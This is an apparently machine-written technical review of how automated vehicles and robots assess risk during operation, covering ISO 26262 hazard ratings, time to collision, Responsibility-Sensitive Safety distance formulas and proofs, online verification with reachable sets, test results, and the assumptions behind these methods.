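# Dynamic risk assessment for automated vehicles and robots during operation

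## Judging risk before use and during use

Dynamic risk assessment means estimating, while a machine is running, how dangerous its current situation or next intended movement is. An automated car that slows when its sensors detect rain and a robot arm that slows when a worker steps closer both rely on such an estimate. Risk here combines the probability of harm with how severe that harm would be. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as approaching an obstacle too fast to stop. Safety engineers developed dynamic risk assessment to supplement the much older practice of assessing a machine's dangers once, before anyone uses it.

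### Hazard analysis before sale

For cars, the older practice follows ISO 26262, an international standard on faults in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. Its third part, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), covers the early stage at which engineers define a function, such as automatic lane keeping, and analyse what could go wrong with it. They pair each hazard with the situations in which it could occur, because steering that locks is more dangerous on a motorway than in a car park. They call each pair a hazardous event and rate its severity (the likely injuries), exposure (how often the car is in that situation) and controllability (how well the driver, or anyone else involved, could still prevent the accident).

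A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A, the least strict, to D. The table is equivalent to adding the ratings. Severity is rated from 1 to 3, exposure from 1 to 4 and controllability from 1 to 3, where 3 is the hardest to control. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, and each point less lowers the level by one step. A total of 6 or below requires only ordinary quality management. Locked steering on a motorway scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which gives ASIL D. The level determines how rigorously engineers must guard against the fault.

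NHTSA, the US road safety agency, sponsored a worked example for a generic lane-centring system. The analysts found five vehicle-level hazards and derived 47 functional safety requirements from them, plus 26 additional requirements. The hazards were rated from ASIL B to D where the design keeps the driver engaged. All five were rated D where the driver might stop paying attention or the car drives itself, probably because the hazards are less controllable when nobody is watching the road to correct a steering fault.

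Such an analysis can partly account for context. In *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026), engineers rated eight hazards of an unmanned depot vehicle separately for two speed ranges. Below 10 mph, the vehicle stops within 10 metres, while at 10 to 25 mph, an impact could kill. The engineers also separated zones with restricted access from zones where pedestrians walk freely. But people chose these categories in advance, and the ratings depend on expert judgement, as *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on industrial hazard analyses, also notes.

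*Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) notes that ISO 26262 specifies neither the acceptable level of risk nor how much each prescribed measure reduces risk. This caused little trouble for cars with a driver, because the driver's ability served as the reference. If a person could override the system, society already tolerated roughly that much risk. Automated driving removes this reference, and a 2022 European regulation now requires manufacturers to define acceptance criteria themselves.

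### What the worst case costs

Engineers who must fix a safeguard's settings before sale have to choose them for the worst conditions they expect. Suppose a car must always be able to stop within 50 metres of clear road, ignoring reaction time. Braking distance is v²/2a, where v is speed and a is deceleration, so the highest permitted speed is √(2 × 50 × a). If deceleration is about 7 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one, the car could travel at about 95 km/h in the dry and 72 km/h in the wet. If the engineers can enter only one deceleration value, they must use 4 m/s², which lowers the car's top permitted speed on dry roads by about a quarter. If they expect snow, they must lower it further.

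Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, calculated the safe gap between two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h). It exceeds half a kilometre when the rear car is on ice and the front car is on a good surface. A fixed gap that long would be unacceptable on a warm summer day, and other drivers would pull into it. Similar problems arise around pedestrians. In its project description *Dynamic Risk Managment for Autonomous Vehicles in Pedestrian Zones*, the German university RPTU says that vehicles are out of action unacceptably often because of overly conservative assumptions about how people nearby will behave.

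The main proponents give this cost as their motive. Weiss and Trapp (2019), in *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems*, argued that strict worst-case assumptions would make it impossible to develop autonomous systems at reasonable cost. Trapp, Weiß and Schneider (2018), in *Towards safety-awareness and dynamic safety management*, had proposed giving systems safety models to evaluate during operation. They were concerned about uncertainty, which grows as machines cooperate with each other and rely on artificial intelligence.

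A separate question is whether the analysis before sale makes sense for a vehicle that drives itself. *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a fault that limits braking to 4 m/s² on dry asphalt. With a human driver this is a hazard, because the driver expects stronger brakes and may be approaching a pedestrian at speed. An automated driving system that has measured its own reduced braking can keep a longer gap and drive more slowly. If its designers also instruct it to avoid braking harder than 3 m/s² for the passengers' comfort, it will rarely need more than 4 m/s². So exposure, which the standard treats as an input, depends on the vehicle's own decisions, and an analyst who takes it as given risks circular reasoning. Exposure also varies with place and season, for example with snow, but a rating made before sale applies everywhere.

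Warg and colleagues add that the number of situations is practically infinite. In *Run-Time Risk Mitigation in Automated Vehicles*, Gleirscher (2017) combined only ten causes of danger, among them a sensor fault, an inattentive driver and low fuel, in one generic driving situation, and obtained 7,128 reachable states with 51,984 transitions between them. Counting only the direct routes into an undesired event cut this to a manageable 112 states and 372 transitions, but real driving has many more causes and situations.

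It is also unclear what controllability means in a car without a driver. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes splitting it into transferability, roughly whether a fallback inside the vehicle can take over in time, and predictability, whether people outside can anticipate what the vehicle will do. The proposal keeps the standard's own rating and adds these two as supporting evidence, so it improves the analysis done before sale but doesn't move any of it into operation.

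### Estimating risk while the machine runs

Assessing risk during use goes back at least to the 2000s. In the traditional method, engineers divide space into safe and unsafe areas and keep the vehicle out of the unsafe ones. In *Dynamic risk assessment in autonomous vehicles motion planning*, Wardziński (2008) replaced this with a control system that assesses the risk of the current and foreseen situations and plans the vehicle's movement accordingly. He tried the idea on two simulated scenarios. A companion work, *Safety assurance strategies for autonomous vehicles* (2008), contrasts this approach with barriers, which are safeguards that engineers choose during hazard analysis. Automatic braking, for example, is a barrier that can stop a threat from becoming an accident.

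Work on aero engines gave another reason for judging risk during use. *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in 'Intelligent' Aero-Engine Control* (Kurd, Kelly and colleagues, 2009) considers engine surge, a violent disturbance of the airflow that can cost the engine its thrust or destroy it. Controllers normally keep a margin from surge, 6.6 per cent in the paper's example. For an aircraft about to collide with something, the paper gives a margin of 1 per cent, because maximum thrust then matters more than the health of the engine. Limits fixed before use can therefore be wrong in an emergency. Kurd and colleagues also concluded that the system must predict risk as well as estimate present risk, because the engine may have developed a new problem by the time the controller has worked out a remedy for the first.

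*Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) describes a cycle that repeats throughout operation. The system monitors its surroundings and itself, analyses what it finds, plans how to perform as well as possible within safe limits, and carries out the plan. Dynamic risk assessment is part of the analysis step and consists of three tasks: choosing which features of the situation to observe, projecting those features into the future, and rating the projected situation.

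A street lined with parked cars shows what the tasks involve. Koopman and colleagues remark that traffic would stand still all day if an automated car treated every parked car as certain to hide a child about to run out. Human drivers go by context, and an automated car can do something similar. It might observe the time of day, whether children are present and whether a ball has rolled into the road. Projection then requires an assumption about what happens next, for example that a child is unlikely to appear late at night but quite likely to follow a ball. The rating combines the probability of a collision with how badly the child would be hurt at the car's current speed. If the result is too high, the car slows to a crawl.

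Each task can introduce errors. A system cannot respond to a feature that its designers left out, and an early method from Schneider's institute ignored road layout, weather, lighting and traffic rules so that it would work in any situation. Its successor, SINADRA, accounts for these factors with a Bayesian network, a graph of linked probabilities that experts can draw up or engineers can partly fit to data. For projection, engineers can assume that everyone keeps their present speed, or they can make a worst-case assumption, which sets a limit on what others can do and is treated as fact in the calculation. To rate the risk, engineers can use the time left before a collision, the expected severity, or a hazard rate, which is the number of dangerous events expected per hour under present conditions.

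A machine can use the assessment in three places. One is the motion planner, which works out where to go next. The assessment can give the planner a limit, so that it considers only movements within that limit. In *Friction-Aware Speed Planning with Gaussian Process Uncertainty and Chance-Constrained Model Predictive Control*, Karyotakis, Murgovski and colleagues describe a car that estimates the friction of the road ahead and how uncertain that estimate is, then plans a speed from which it can stop within a set distance at a chosen level of risk. The car therefore doesn't have to drive as if the road were always wet.

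The assessment can instead check a finished trajectory just before the vehicle follows it. The planner can then be complicated, even a neural network that no one can fully analyse, because a simpler check examines its output. One such check is a safe-distance rule, which calculates the gap needed to stop in time. Finally, the assessment can take place in a runtime monitor, a component that watches the running system and reports faults or danger. The monitor then adjusts the margins that the planner or the check uses, rather than judging individual trajectories. For example, it can lower the assumed braking strength when rain starts.

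Timing matters for a monitor of this kind. In *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs*, researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer consider a car that is keeping a correct distance in dry weather when rain begins. The distance is now too short, although neither driver nor machine has done anything wrong. The car needs time to widen the gap, and meanwhile it must still have enough braking power to avoid a crash if the vehicle ahead stops hard. If it does not, the researchers propose that it abandon the journey and stop safely.

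Schneider and colleagues separate dynamic risk assessment from dynamic capability assessment, which concerns the system's own condition, such as worn brakes, a dirty camera or a missing signal from a cooperating machine. Their example is a baler that takes over the speed and steering of the tractor pulling it. The baler's maker cannot know in advance which tractor a farmer will use. Each machine therefore carries a certificate that lists what it guarantees under which conditions, and the machines compare certificates when they connect, which might result in a lower top speed with an older tractor. The two assessments are connected because whether a fault is dangerous depends on the situation. A weak brake might be tolerable at walking pace in an empty yard, but on a busy road it should cause the vehicle to stop.

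Adapting to current conditions improves performance, but it makes safety depend on sensors and models in a way that a fixed limit does not. If the rain sensor fails on a wet road, a car that always assumes the road is wet is still safe, but a car that adapts may not be. Kurd and colleagues had already warned that faulty or delayed readings would produce wrong estimates and wrong remedies. Schneider and colleagues accept that parts of the assessment, especially those using artificial intelligence, may never be as reliable as engineers require conventional safety software to be. They would keep a simple, traditional safeguard as a final backup. This seems right, but the safeguard must be loose enough not to cancel the performance gain, and someone still has to justify how loose it is.

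### Who accepts the risk

A machine that continues operating because it rates the danger as low enough may seem to have made a moral choice that belongs to people. *Dynamic Risk Assessment in Autonomous Systems*, a session at the DATE conference, states that assessing risk during operation implies a moral decision about how safe is safe enough.

Most of the choices automated vehicles face are undramatic. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) reports experts' views on ordinary manoeuvres such as overtaking. Staying behind a slow vehicle poses little risk at first, but hesitating for long can make the situation less safe. One expert held that automated vehicles should match the speed of surrounding traffic, even if that means breaking the posted limit, when rigid obedience would raise the risk. Salem and colleagues cite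 the researcher Goodall for the view that thinking in terms of risk suits such cases better than the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about whom an unavoidable crash should hit. On this view, weighing risks always yields a recommendation, and people can inspect and adjust the weights.

Mario Trapp, who directs one of the Fraunhofer institutes, argues in Fraunhofer's *The Story of Resilience, Part 4* (2023) that present systems do not decide whether a risk is acceptable. In his view, a collision probability calculated on board only triggers a rule that engineers wrote, having judged beforehand that following it leaves an acceptable risk. He thinks engineers should keep making that judgement.

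Trapp's answer makes clear who is responsible, which matters to regulators and courts, but it is less convincing on the moral content of the rule. The abstract of a German talk, SafeTRANS's *Künstliche Moral im dynamischen Risikomanagement* ("Artificial morality in dynamic risk management"), starts from the fact that engineers can no longer examine each situation individually. On this view, the way a system balances risk against benefit is part of an artificial morality that people must design to agree with social values. The two positions are compatible. Engineers choose the threshold, but the machine applies it in situations they did not foresee, so they need to examine the behaviour the threshold produces as well as its value.

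### Software that acts

The same choice between fixed limits and judgement in the moment now arises for software agents. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a mail program, a file system or a payment service. A single action, such as sending an email or editing a file, is a tool call, and a sequence of actions proposed before the agent carries it out is an action plan. The people who deploy an agent can forbid it to delete files, which is safe but also prevents it from tidying a folder, much as always assuming a wet road slows a car on a dry one. Or they can have a monitor check each deletion beforehand, considering which file it is, who asked and whether a backup exists. The laws of motion provide much of the projection for a car, but the monitor has no similar equations for the consequences of deleting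 a file.

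## Safe distances derived from the laws of motion

A car cannot change speed or direction faster than its tyres allow. Engineers who know the positions and speeds of two cars, and can set limits on how hard each will brake or accelerate, can therefore calculate whether the cars could still collide. The result follows from the laws of motion, but it holds on a real road only as far as the cars stay within those limits.

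### Time to collision

The simplest calculation assumes that nobody reacts. Time to collision, which Hayward proposed in 1972, is the time until two road users would collide if neither changed speed or direction. For one car following another, it is the gap divided by the closing speed:

TTC = d / (v_r − v_f)

where d is the gap, v_r is the rear car's speed and v_f is the front car's speed. A car travelling at 25 m/s, 20 metres behind a car travelling at 20 m/s, has a time to collision of 4 seconds.

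Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, review time to collision and many other criticality metrics, which are numbers that rank traffic situations by how close they are to an accident. They consider time to collision well suited to car-following. An automatic braking system can use it to decide when to warn the driver, and computers can calculate it quickly enough to search large recordings of motorway traffic for dangerous moments. Recorded data are needed to determine how often low values precede crashes.

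The time-to-collision formula does not account for the possibility that the front car will brake suddenly. Suppose two cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 20 metres apart. The closing speed is zero, so the time to collision is infinite. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² one second later, the rear car hits the front car at roughly 14 m/s (50 km/h), about 2.5 seconds after the front car began to brake.

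*DriveMCP* (2026), a prototype driver-assistance system, replaces a closing speed of zero with a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. The resulting time to collision is still very large, which signals no danger. The system therefore also raises a flag whenever the gap is shorter than the cars' speed and the road's friction require.

Westhofen and colleagues point out a different problem at junctions. A program that represents each vehicle as a single point moving at constant speed will rarely predict that two points reach the same place at the same instant, even when the vehicles' paths cross, so time to collision is infinite in many dangerous scenes. Giving vehicles their real size or calculating several possible trajectories for each one can reduce the problem, but the reviewers still advise against relying on time to collision alone at urban junctions.

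### The RSS safe distance

A safe gap has to allow for what the front car might do next. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules built on this idea. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" derives safe distances because, it argues, road testing could not show that automated vehicles are safe enough. Human driving causes a fatal accident about once in a million hours. The paper argues that society would expect machines to be a thousand times safer, and that demonstrating this on the road would take about 30 billion miles. The testing would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software.

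They also ruled out absolute safety. A car in the middle lane of a motorway, with other cars on every side, can do nothing to stop one of them from hitting it. Their goal was that an automated car should never cause an accident and should be able to compensate for other people's reasonable mistakes. They took this from the legal duty of care and expressed it as five rules:

1. A car must not run into the vehicle ahead of it.
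2. It must not force its way into a gap that is too small.
3. It must not insist on its right of way when others fail to yield.
4. It must take extra care where its view is restricted.
5. It must prevent any accident that it can prevent without causing a different one.

The safe following distance comes from the worst case that the first rule allows for. The front car (the leader) brakes as hard as it can. The rear car (the follower) accelerates during its response time, then brakes more gently than the leader until it stops. The gap must be at least the distance the follower travels minus the distance the leader travels.

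Let ρ be the follower's response time, a its maximum acceleration during that time, b the braking it is sure to achieve afterwards, and B the hardest braking expected of the leader. At constant acceleration, the follower covers v_r ρ + ½aρ² while responding and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ. It then needs another (v_r + aρ)²/2b to stop. The leader covers v_f²/2B. The safe distance is therefore:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

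If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The table gives the terms for two cars travelling at 20 m/s, with a response time of 1 second, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the follower and 8 m/s² for the leader.

| Term | What it covers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| v_r ρ | Distance at the present speed during the response time | 20 m |
| ½aρ² | Extra distance if the follower is accelerating | 1 m |
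| (v_r + aρ)²/2b | Follower's braking distance from 22 m/s | 60.5 m |
| −v_f²/2B | Leader's braking distance | −25 m |
| d_min | Safe distance | 56.5 m |

The safe distance depends heavily on the parameters. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, quotes the same three acceleration values but a response time of 0.3 seconds, which is more realistic for a computer and gives a distance of about 34 metres. If engineers set no limit on the leader's braking, the last term disappears and the distance grows to 81.5 metres, because the follower must be ready for the leader to stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that this would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to set reasonable values.

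Papers also differ on what b means. Hasuo describes it as the hardest braking that is still comfortable, while Koopman and colleagues describe it as the least the follower's brakes can deliver. The formula is the same, but only Hasuo's reading leaves the follower some braking power in reserve, which gives it a better chance of avoiding a collision if an assumption fails.

Robot arms near people use a separation distance with similar terms for reaction time and stopping.

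### Why the follower never hits the leader

RSS classes a situation as dangerous when the gap is shorter than the safe distance. The follower must then make a "proper response". For up to ρ seconds, it may do anything within its acceleration limit. After that, it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it may not set off while the situation is dangerous. The leader may do anything except brake harder than B or reverse.

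One of the proof's two parts shows that a follower which starts at the safe distance can always stop in time. In the worst case the leader brakes harder than the follower, so once the follower is the faster car, it stays faster until it stops. The gap may grow at first, if the follower starts out slower, but once it starts to shrink it keeps shrinking until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, so it is enough to check those two moments. The safe distance guarantees that the cars do not touch at the end.

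The other part extends this to a whole journey by induction. The follower sets off only when the gap is safe, so the gap would have to become dangerous before the follower could hit the leader. As soon as the gap becomes dangerous, the follower begins its proper response, and by the first part it can stop in time. Either the gap becomes safe again, or the follower stops and waits until it is. Both cases restore the starting condition, so the same argument applies again for the rest of the journey.

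The follower can apply this reasoning to each nearby vehicle separately and obey the strictest resulting limit. The rules had to be chosen carefully to make this possible. For example, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that an extra rule requiring a car to speed up when someone approaches quickly from behind could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front. The proof would then have to consider all the vehicles at once.

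*Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) checks the argument with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. It proves that cars that obey the rules for motion along the lane do not collide. The proof relies on the point where the follower could stop staying behind the point where the leader could stop throughout the drive. Strauss and Mitsch also compiled controllers from the proved model into Python code that keeps the guarantee.

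All these proofs require B to be greater than b. Koopman and colleagues showed that otherwise the cars can collide even at the distance the formula gives. For example, suppose a follower at 30 m/s can brake at 8 m/s² and a leader at 20 m/s brakes at only 4 m/s². Ignoring response time, the follower stops in 56.25 metres and the leader in 50, so the formula gives a safe distance of 6.25 metres. But the follower starts 10 m/s faster and gains 12.5 metres on the leader before their speeds become equal. The cars therefore collide while both are still braking, even though the follower's calculated stopping point is not beyond the leader's.

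Koopman and colleagues' corrected formula also calculates the gap needed at the moment when the two vehicles' speeds are equal, and uses that gap if it is larger. The correction matters only if engineers assume that the leader brakes less hard than the follower, which they might do to shorten the gap behind a heavily loaded lorry.

RSS has similar formulas for other situations. When two cars approach each other in one lane, both must brake, and the one on the wrong side must brake harder. With the values above, and braking of 8 m/s² for the car on the wrong side, the safe distance is about 133 metres. RSS also defines a safe sideways distance. According to *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026), a situation is dangerous only if the cars are too close both along the lane and across it. Otherwise, two cars side by side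 in neighbouring lanes would always count as in danger.

A proof about the rules doesn't show that a particular car's software follows them. Hasuo notes that compliance is hard to prove for a modern driving system, which contains machine learning and a lot of numerical optimisation. He recommends the simplex architecture, in which a complex controller drives the car while a simple module checks the RSS condition. When the condition is about to fail, the module hands control to a second, simple controller that carries out the proper response. Safety then depends only on the checking module and the second controller.

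### Checking every legal future

Each RSS rule covers one kind of situation, such as following or crossing, and needs its own proof. Hasuo expects a complete set of rules to take enormous effort. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff estimate that there are at least 10^82 traffic situations, even if each variable can take only 20 values. They therefore have the car verify its plan several times a second, in whatever situation it meets.

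The method relies on reachable sets. A vehicle's reachable set at a future time contains every state, such as position and speed, that it could have then, given its present state, the measurement uncertainty and the limits on its movement. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake or accelerate at up to 8 m/s² could be anywhere between 16 and 24 metres ahead after one second, a range of 8 metres. The range grows to 32 metres after two seconds and, if no speed limit applies, to about 71 metres after three.

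Because the sets grow so fast, a car that had to avoid them for its whole journey could hardly move. Pek and colleagues make the sets smaller by assuming that other road users drive legally. Under this assumption, vehicles never reverse in a lane, never accelerate beyond a set maximum speed, and change only into lanes that run in their direction. If a road user breaks one of these rules, the software drops that assumption for that road user and calculates a larger set.

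*Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, by Pek and Althoff, describes the check in detail. The ordinary planner proposes a trajectory, usually based on what other people will most probably do. The verifier compares it with everything they could legally do and finds the last moment at which the car could still leave the proposed trajectory and avoid a collision. From there it plans a fail-safe trajectory, which brakes or swerves to reach a state that the car can keep safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a permitted place. The car follows the proposed trajectory only if the verifier has found a fail-safe trajectory.

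If the check fails, the car continues on the last plan that passed. If no new plan passes in time, it carries out the escape at the end of that plan. Safety again follows by induction. The car begins at a standstill, which is safe, and in each later cycle it has either a new verified plan or the old one, which already allowed for everything that others could legally do.

A car can sometimes avoid an obstacle by swerving when it is too late to brake. With the limits that Pek and Althoff set for their test car, a car at 15 m/s needs about 33 metres to brake for a stationary obstacle but about 18.5 metres to move into the next lane, if that lane is free. Allowing both options lets the car keep to its planned trajectory for longer.

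When software checks finished trajectories, only the checking software needs proof, not the planner. Prototypes of Pek and colleagues' checking modules contain only a few thousand lines of code. *SanDRA* (2025) applies the same kind of check to driving decisions proposed by a large language model. It calculates which movements would carry out the proposed action legally without entering space that other road users could occupy, and it keeps a fail-safe trajectory ready.

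### Test drives and recorded traffic

Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, demonstrated an earlier version in test drives with an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. Pek and Althoff later carried out 127 drives with a BMW 7 Series. In one scenario, they replaced the planner with a deliberately bad one that chose random speeds and wove from side to side, and put a foam car in the BMW's lane. The planner accelerated the BMW to about 10 m/s without reacting to the foam car. The verifier's fail-safe trajectory then took over and stopped the BMW directly in front of the foam car.

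In another scenario, a vehicle cut in and braked hard, and the test car swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, a pedestrian stepped into the lane, and the car moved into the next lane before stopping. The car avoided a collision in all 127 drives, and each verification took 13 to 26 milliseconds in the three scenarios.

The drives showed that a real car can follow the calculated escapes and that the computer is fast enough. They provide less evidence about other people's behaviour, because the vehicle that cut in and the pedestrian's movement existed only in the car's software. The test car also drove no faster than 15 m/s.

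To find out how often the verifier would intervene in traffic, Pek and Althoff recorded a human driving a 17 km route near Munich four times during an afternoon commute in March 2019. They ran the verifier on the recordings and analysed the drive with the most interventions. Of 6,157 checks, 6,056 (98.36 per cent) passed. They examined the other 101 by hand and judged 47 of them justified. In 26 of these the driver was too close to the car ahead, in 18 the car's picture of its surroundings was too uncertain, and in 3 a pedestrian suddenly entered the road.

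The other 54 were false alarms. The software did not yet include right-of-way rules, so in 33 checks it predicted that other vehicles might turn across the car's path even though they had to give way. Numerical errors caused 14 false alarms, and in 7 a vehicle had left the mapped area by turning into a car park. The longest false alarm lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 30 per cent.

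The 1.64 per cent is a share of checks, not incidents. Each drive took about 23 minutes, so the failed checks add up to roughly 23 seconds of driving. A justified failure means that the vehicle would have had no guaranteed escape if someone nearby had done the worst thing the law allows. It does not mean that the verifier would have prevented a crash, since the human driver went through all 47 justified failures without one.

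Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, tested the technique on critical urban scenarios recorded in real traffic. Even with a planner that ignored other road users, the car executed only safe trajectories. Recorded road users cannot react to the car, so this result too is evidence about the verifier rather than about how the car would perform in live traffic.

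### The assumptions behind the proofs

RSS and online verification both need to assume limits on what other people will do. The most important is how hard the car ahead can brake. Koopman and colleagues note that most vehicles aren't designed to brake above 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but that better tyres or upgraded brakes can raise this limit. Any assumed value might hold most of the time but not always.

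Standards bodies have tried to agree on which assumptions to make. IEEE 2846, issued in 2022 by the engineering association IEEE, defines the minimum assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users that developers must consider in a set of traffic scenarios. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) illustrates the phrase with the question of whether a car should consider that people could jump sideways into the road at any moment, or only what experience makes foreseeable.

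A companion document, IEEE 3321 (2024), gives guidance on finding suitable values for the assumptions. According to the IEEE working group, the 2022 standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and it does not guarantee that a vehicle is safe overall.

The car's own braking ability is also uncertain. Hot or wet brakes, worn tyres, damaged parts and the shape of the road can all reduce braking below the assumed b. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, a car at 10 m/s needs about 51 metres to stop on the level. On a downhill slope of 6 per cent, where gravity works against the brakes, it needs about 128 metres, and on a downhill slope of more than 10 per cent it cannot stop.

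Cornering also uses tyre grip, which leaves less for braking. If the tyres can provide 7 m/s² in total and the curve uses 5 m/s², about 4.9 m/s² remains for braking, because the squares of the cornering and braking accelerations add up to the square of the total.

Both methods also assume that the car has detected the other road users. Pek and colleagues allow for errors in measuring a vehicle's position and speed by starting from a larger set of possible states, but this does not help with a vehicle that the sensors missed altogether.

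### Caution in ordinary traffic

Critics of RSS commonly object that people often drive closer than its distances, so a car that keeps them will seem timid and hold up others. The 56.5 metres in the example is 2.8 seconds of travel. Many drivers learn to leave two seconds, or 40 metres at that speed, which RSS with these parameters would class as dangerous. If every car were 4.5 metres long, a lane could carry about 1,620 cars an hour at the two-second gap and 1,180 at the RSS distance.

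*ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous test scenarios, describes the formulas as intentionally conservative. That is desirable when guaranteeing the safety of cars on the road, but unhelpful when searching for situations that are difficult but survivable. Hasuo also wants less conservative rules, because the present ones can reduce comfort, progress and fuel efficiency.

The parameters determine how cautious the formulas are. Pek and Althoff assumed a response time of 0.3 seconds, braking of 4 m/s² for their own car and at most 5 m/s² for others. For two cars at 50 km/h, this gives a safe gap of about 9 metres, while the RSS parameters in the table give about 34 metres. These mild assumptions partly explain the low intervention rate near Munich.

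A car ahead that brakes at 8 m/s² in an emergency would exceed the limit assumed in the proof. The follower could probably still stop on a dry road by braking harder than 4 m/s², but the proof would no longer cover this case.

Defenders of RSS reply that engineers can choose parameters to suit the situation. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that human drivers also make assumptions, for example that the car ahead will not brake like a racing car. It also argues that the parameters set a balance between safety and usefulness, which can differ between cultures.

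Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues already allowed for different values on wet or icy roads. If snow halves both braking limits in the example, the safe distance rises from 56.5 to 92 metres.

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the conditions in which a vehicle may drive into many small domains, each with its own strict limits. Engineers can then prove safety within each domain, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the vehicle has identified the right one. Koopman and colleagues chose this over putting probability distributions into the RSS equations, which would have given up much of the benefit of a proof.

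*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a recent version that uses a vision-language model, a neural network that interprets images and answers in words. Every two seconds, the model takes the front camera's image and reports the road surface (dry, wet or snow), the weather, the time of day and the street lighting. A fixed mapping converts these labels into a friction value and a measure of how well the car can see ahead. These values set the RSS limits, and a conventional controller drives within them, updating its commands 20 times a second. Braking and steering share the available friction, so the car slows before a snowy curve.

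In the CARLA driving simulator, this system completed every trial and outperformed both a conventional controller and one guided by a vision-language model. It did worse when Yang and colleagues removed the adaptation to friction or to visibility. This is good evidence that adjusting the limits helps when the labels are right. But the labels came from the conditions available in the simulator, with snow added by hand, and real roads also have black ice and patches of slush. If the model labels snow as dry road, the controller will apply the wrong limit.

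### What a proof establishes on the road

The RSS proof shows that the follower will not hit the leader if the leader brakes no harder than B and does not reverse, and if the follower has correct measurements, responds within ρ and can brake at b. If the follower does hit the leader, at least one of these conditions was false or the software did not follow the rule. Investigators can look for what failed, and Hasuo suggests that courts could use the rules to decide who is liable.

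The proof does not give the probability of a crash. To estimate it, engineers must measure how often cars ahead brake harder than B, how often the vehicle's own brakes fall short of b and how often its sensors are wrong. With a larger B, fewer cars ahead brake harder than assumed, but the required gap is longer. Choosing B therefore means choosing how often that assumption may fail, even though the formula contains no probability.

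A car can at least detect some failures as they happen. Strauss and Mitsch generate monitors from their proved model. These check whether the model could have produced the changes between successive measurements. If the leader slows faster than the model permits, the monitor reports that the proof no longer applies. The follower can then brake as hard as possible, though the gap may already be too short.

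These proofs also address whether the car is at fault more than whether anyone is hurt. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues call their goal legal safety, meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as others obey the traffic rules. The car may still hit a pedestrian who runs into the road illegally, because the software assumes that people will obey the rules until they break one, and by then it may be too late to stop.

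Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, translated part of RSS into a formal logic of obligations and found that the rules allow a car to facilitate an accident, so they concluded that the rules need refinement. Pek and Althoff object that RSS relies on others following common-sense rules, which people may not do in reality. But Pek and Althoff's own guarantee also depends on others obeying the law, so the two methods differ mainly in how precisely they define acceptable behaviour.

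Correct perception is probably the hardest assumption to justify. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want sensing errors to cause no more than one death in a billion hours of driving, and propose to achieve this with independent sensing subsystems. If two subsystems each failed independently in one hour out of 30,000, both would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Developers could then test each one separately with a manageable amount of data.

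But Yang and colleagues note that rain, fog and snow weaken the signals of cameras, lidar (laser ranging) and radar. If bad weather makes the subsystems fail together, the true rate could be far higher than the product, and developers would need data collected in bad weather to find out by how much.

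## Collision risk computed from predictions and checked against recorded traffic

A safe-distance rule only classifies a gap as long enough or too short. A planner choosing between several imperfect movements needs an estimate of how dangerous each one is. Software can make this estimate by predicting where other road users will probably be over the next few seconds, then combining the probability of a collision with its severity. The estimate does not guarantee safety, and its usefulness depends on how well the predictions match what happens in traffic.

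### Risk as expected severity

Suppose an automated car can pass a cyclist in two ways. If it passes slowly and close, there is a 2 per cent chance of a collision at 5 m/s. If it passes faster and leaves more room, there is a 1 per cent chance of a collision at 12 m/s. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so an engineer might use the squared impact speed as the severity. The risk, calculated as the expected severity, is then 0.02 × 5² = 0.5 for the slow pass and 0.01 × 12² = 1.44 for the fast one, so the fast pass carries almost three times the risk even though a collision is half as likely.

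In real traffic the cyclist could be at many positions, with many headings and speeds, and each combination has its own probability and severity. The risk is the sum over all combinations in which the two road users touch. Because these quantities vary continuously, the sum becomes an integral:

R = ∫ s(θ, v_e, v_o) p(x, y, θ, v_o) dx dy dθ dv_o

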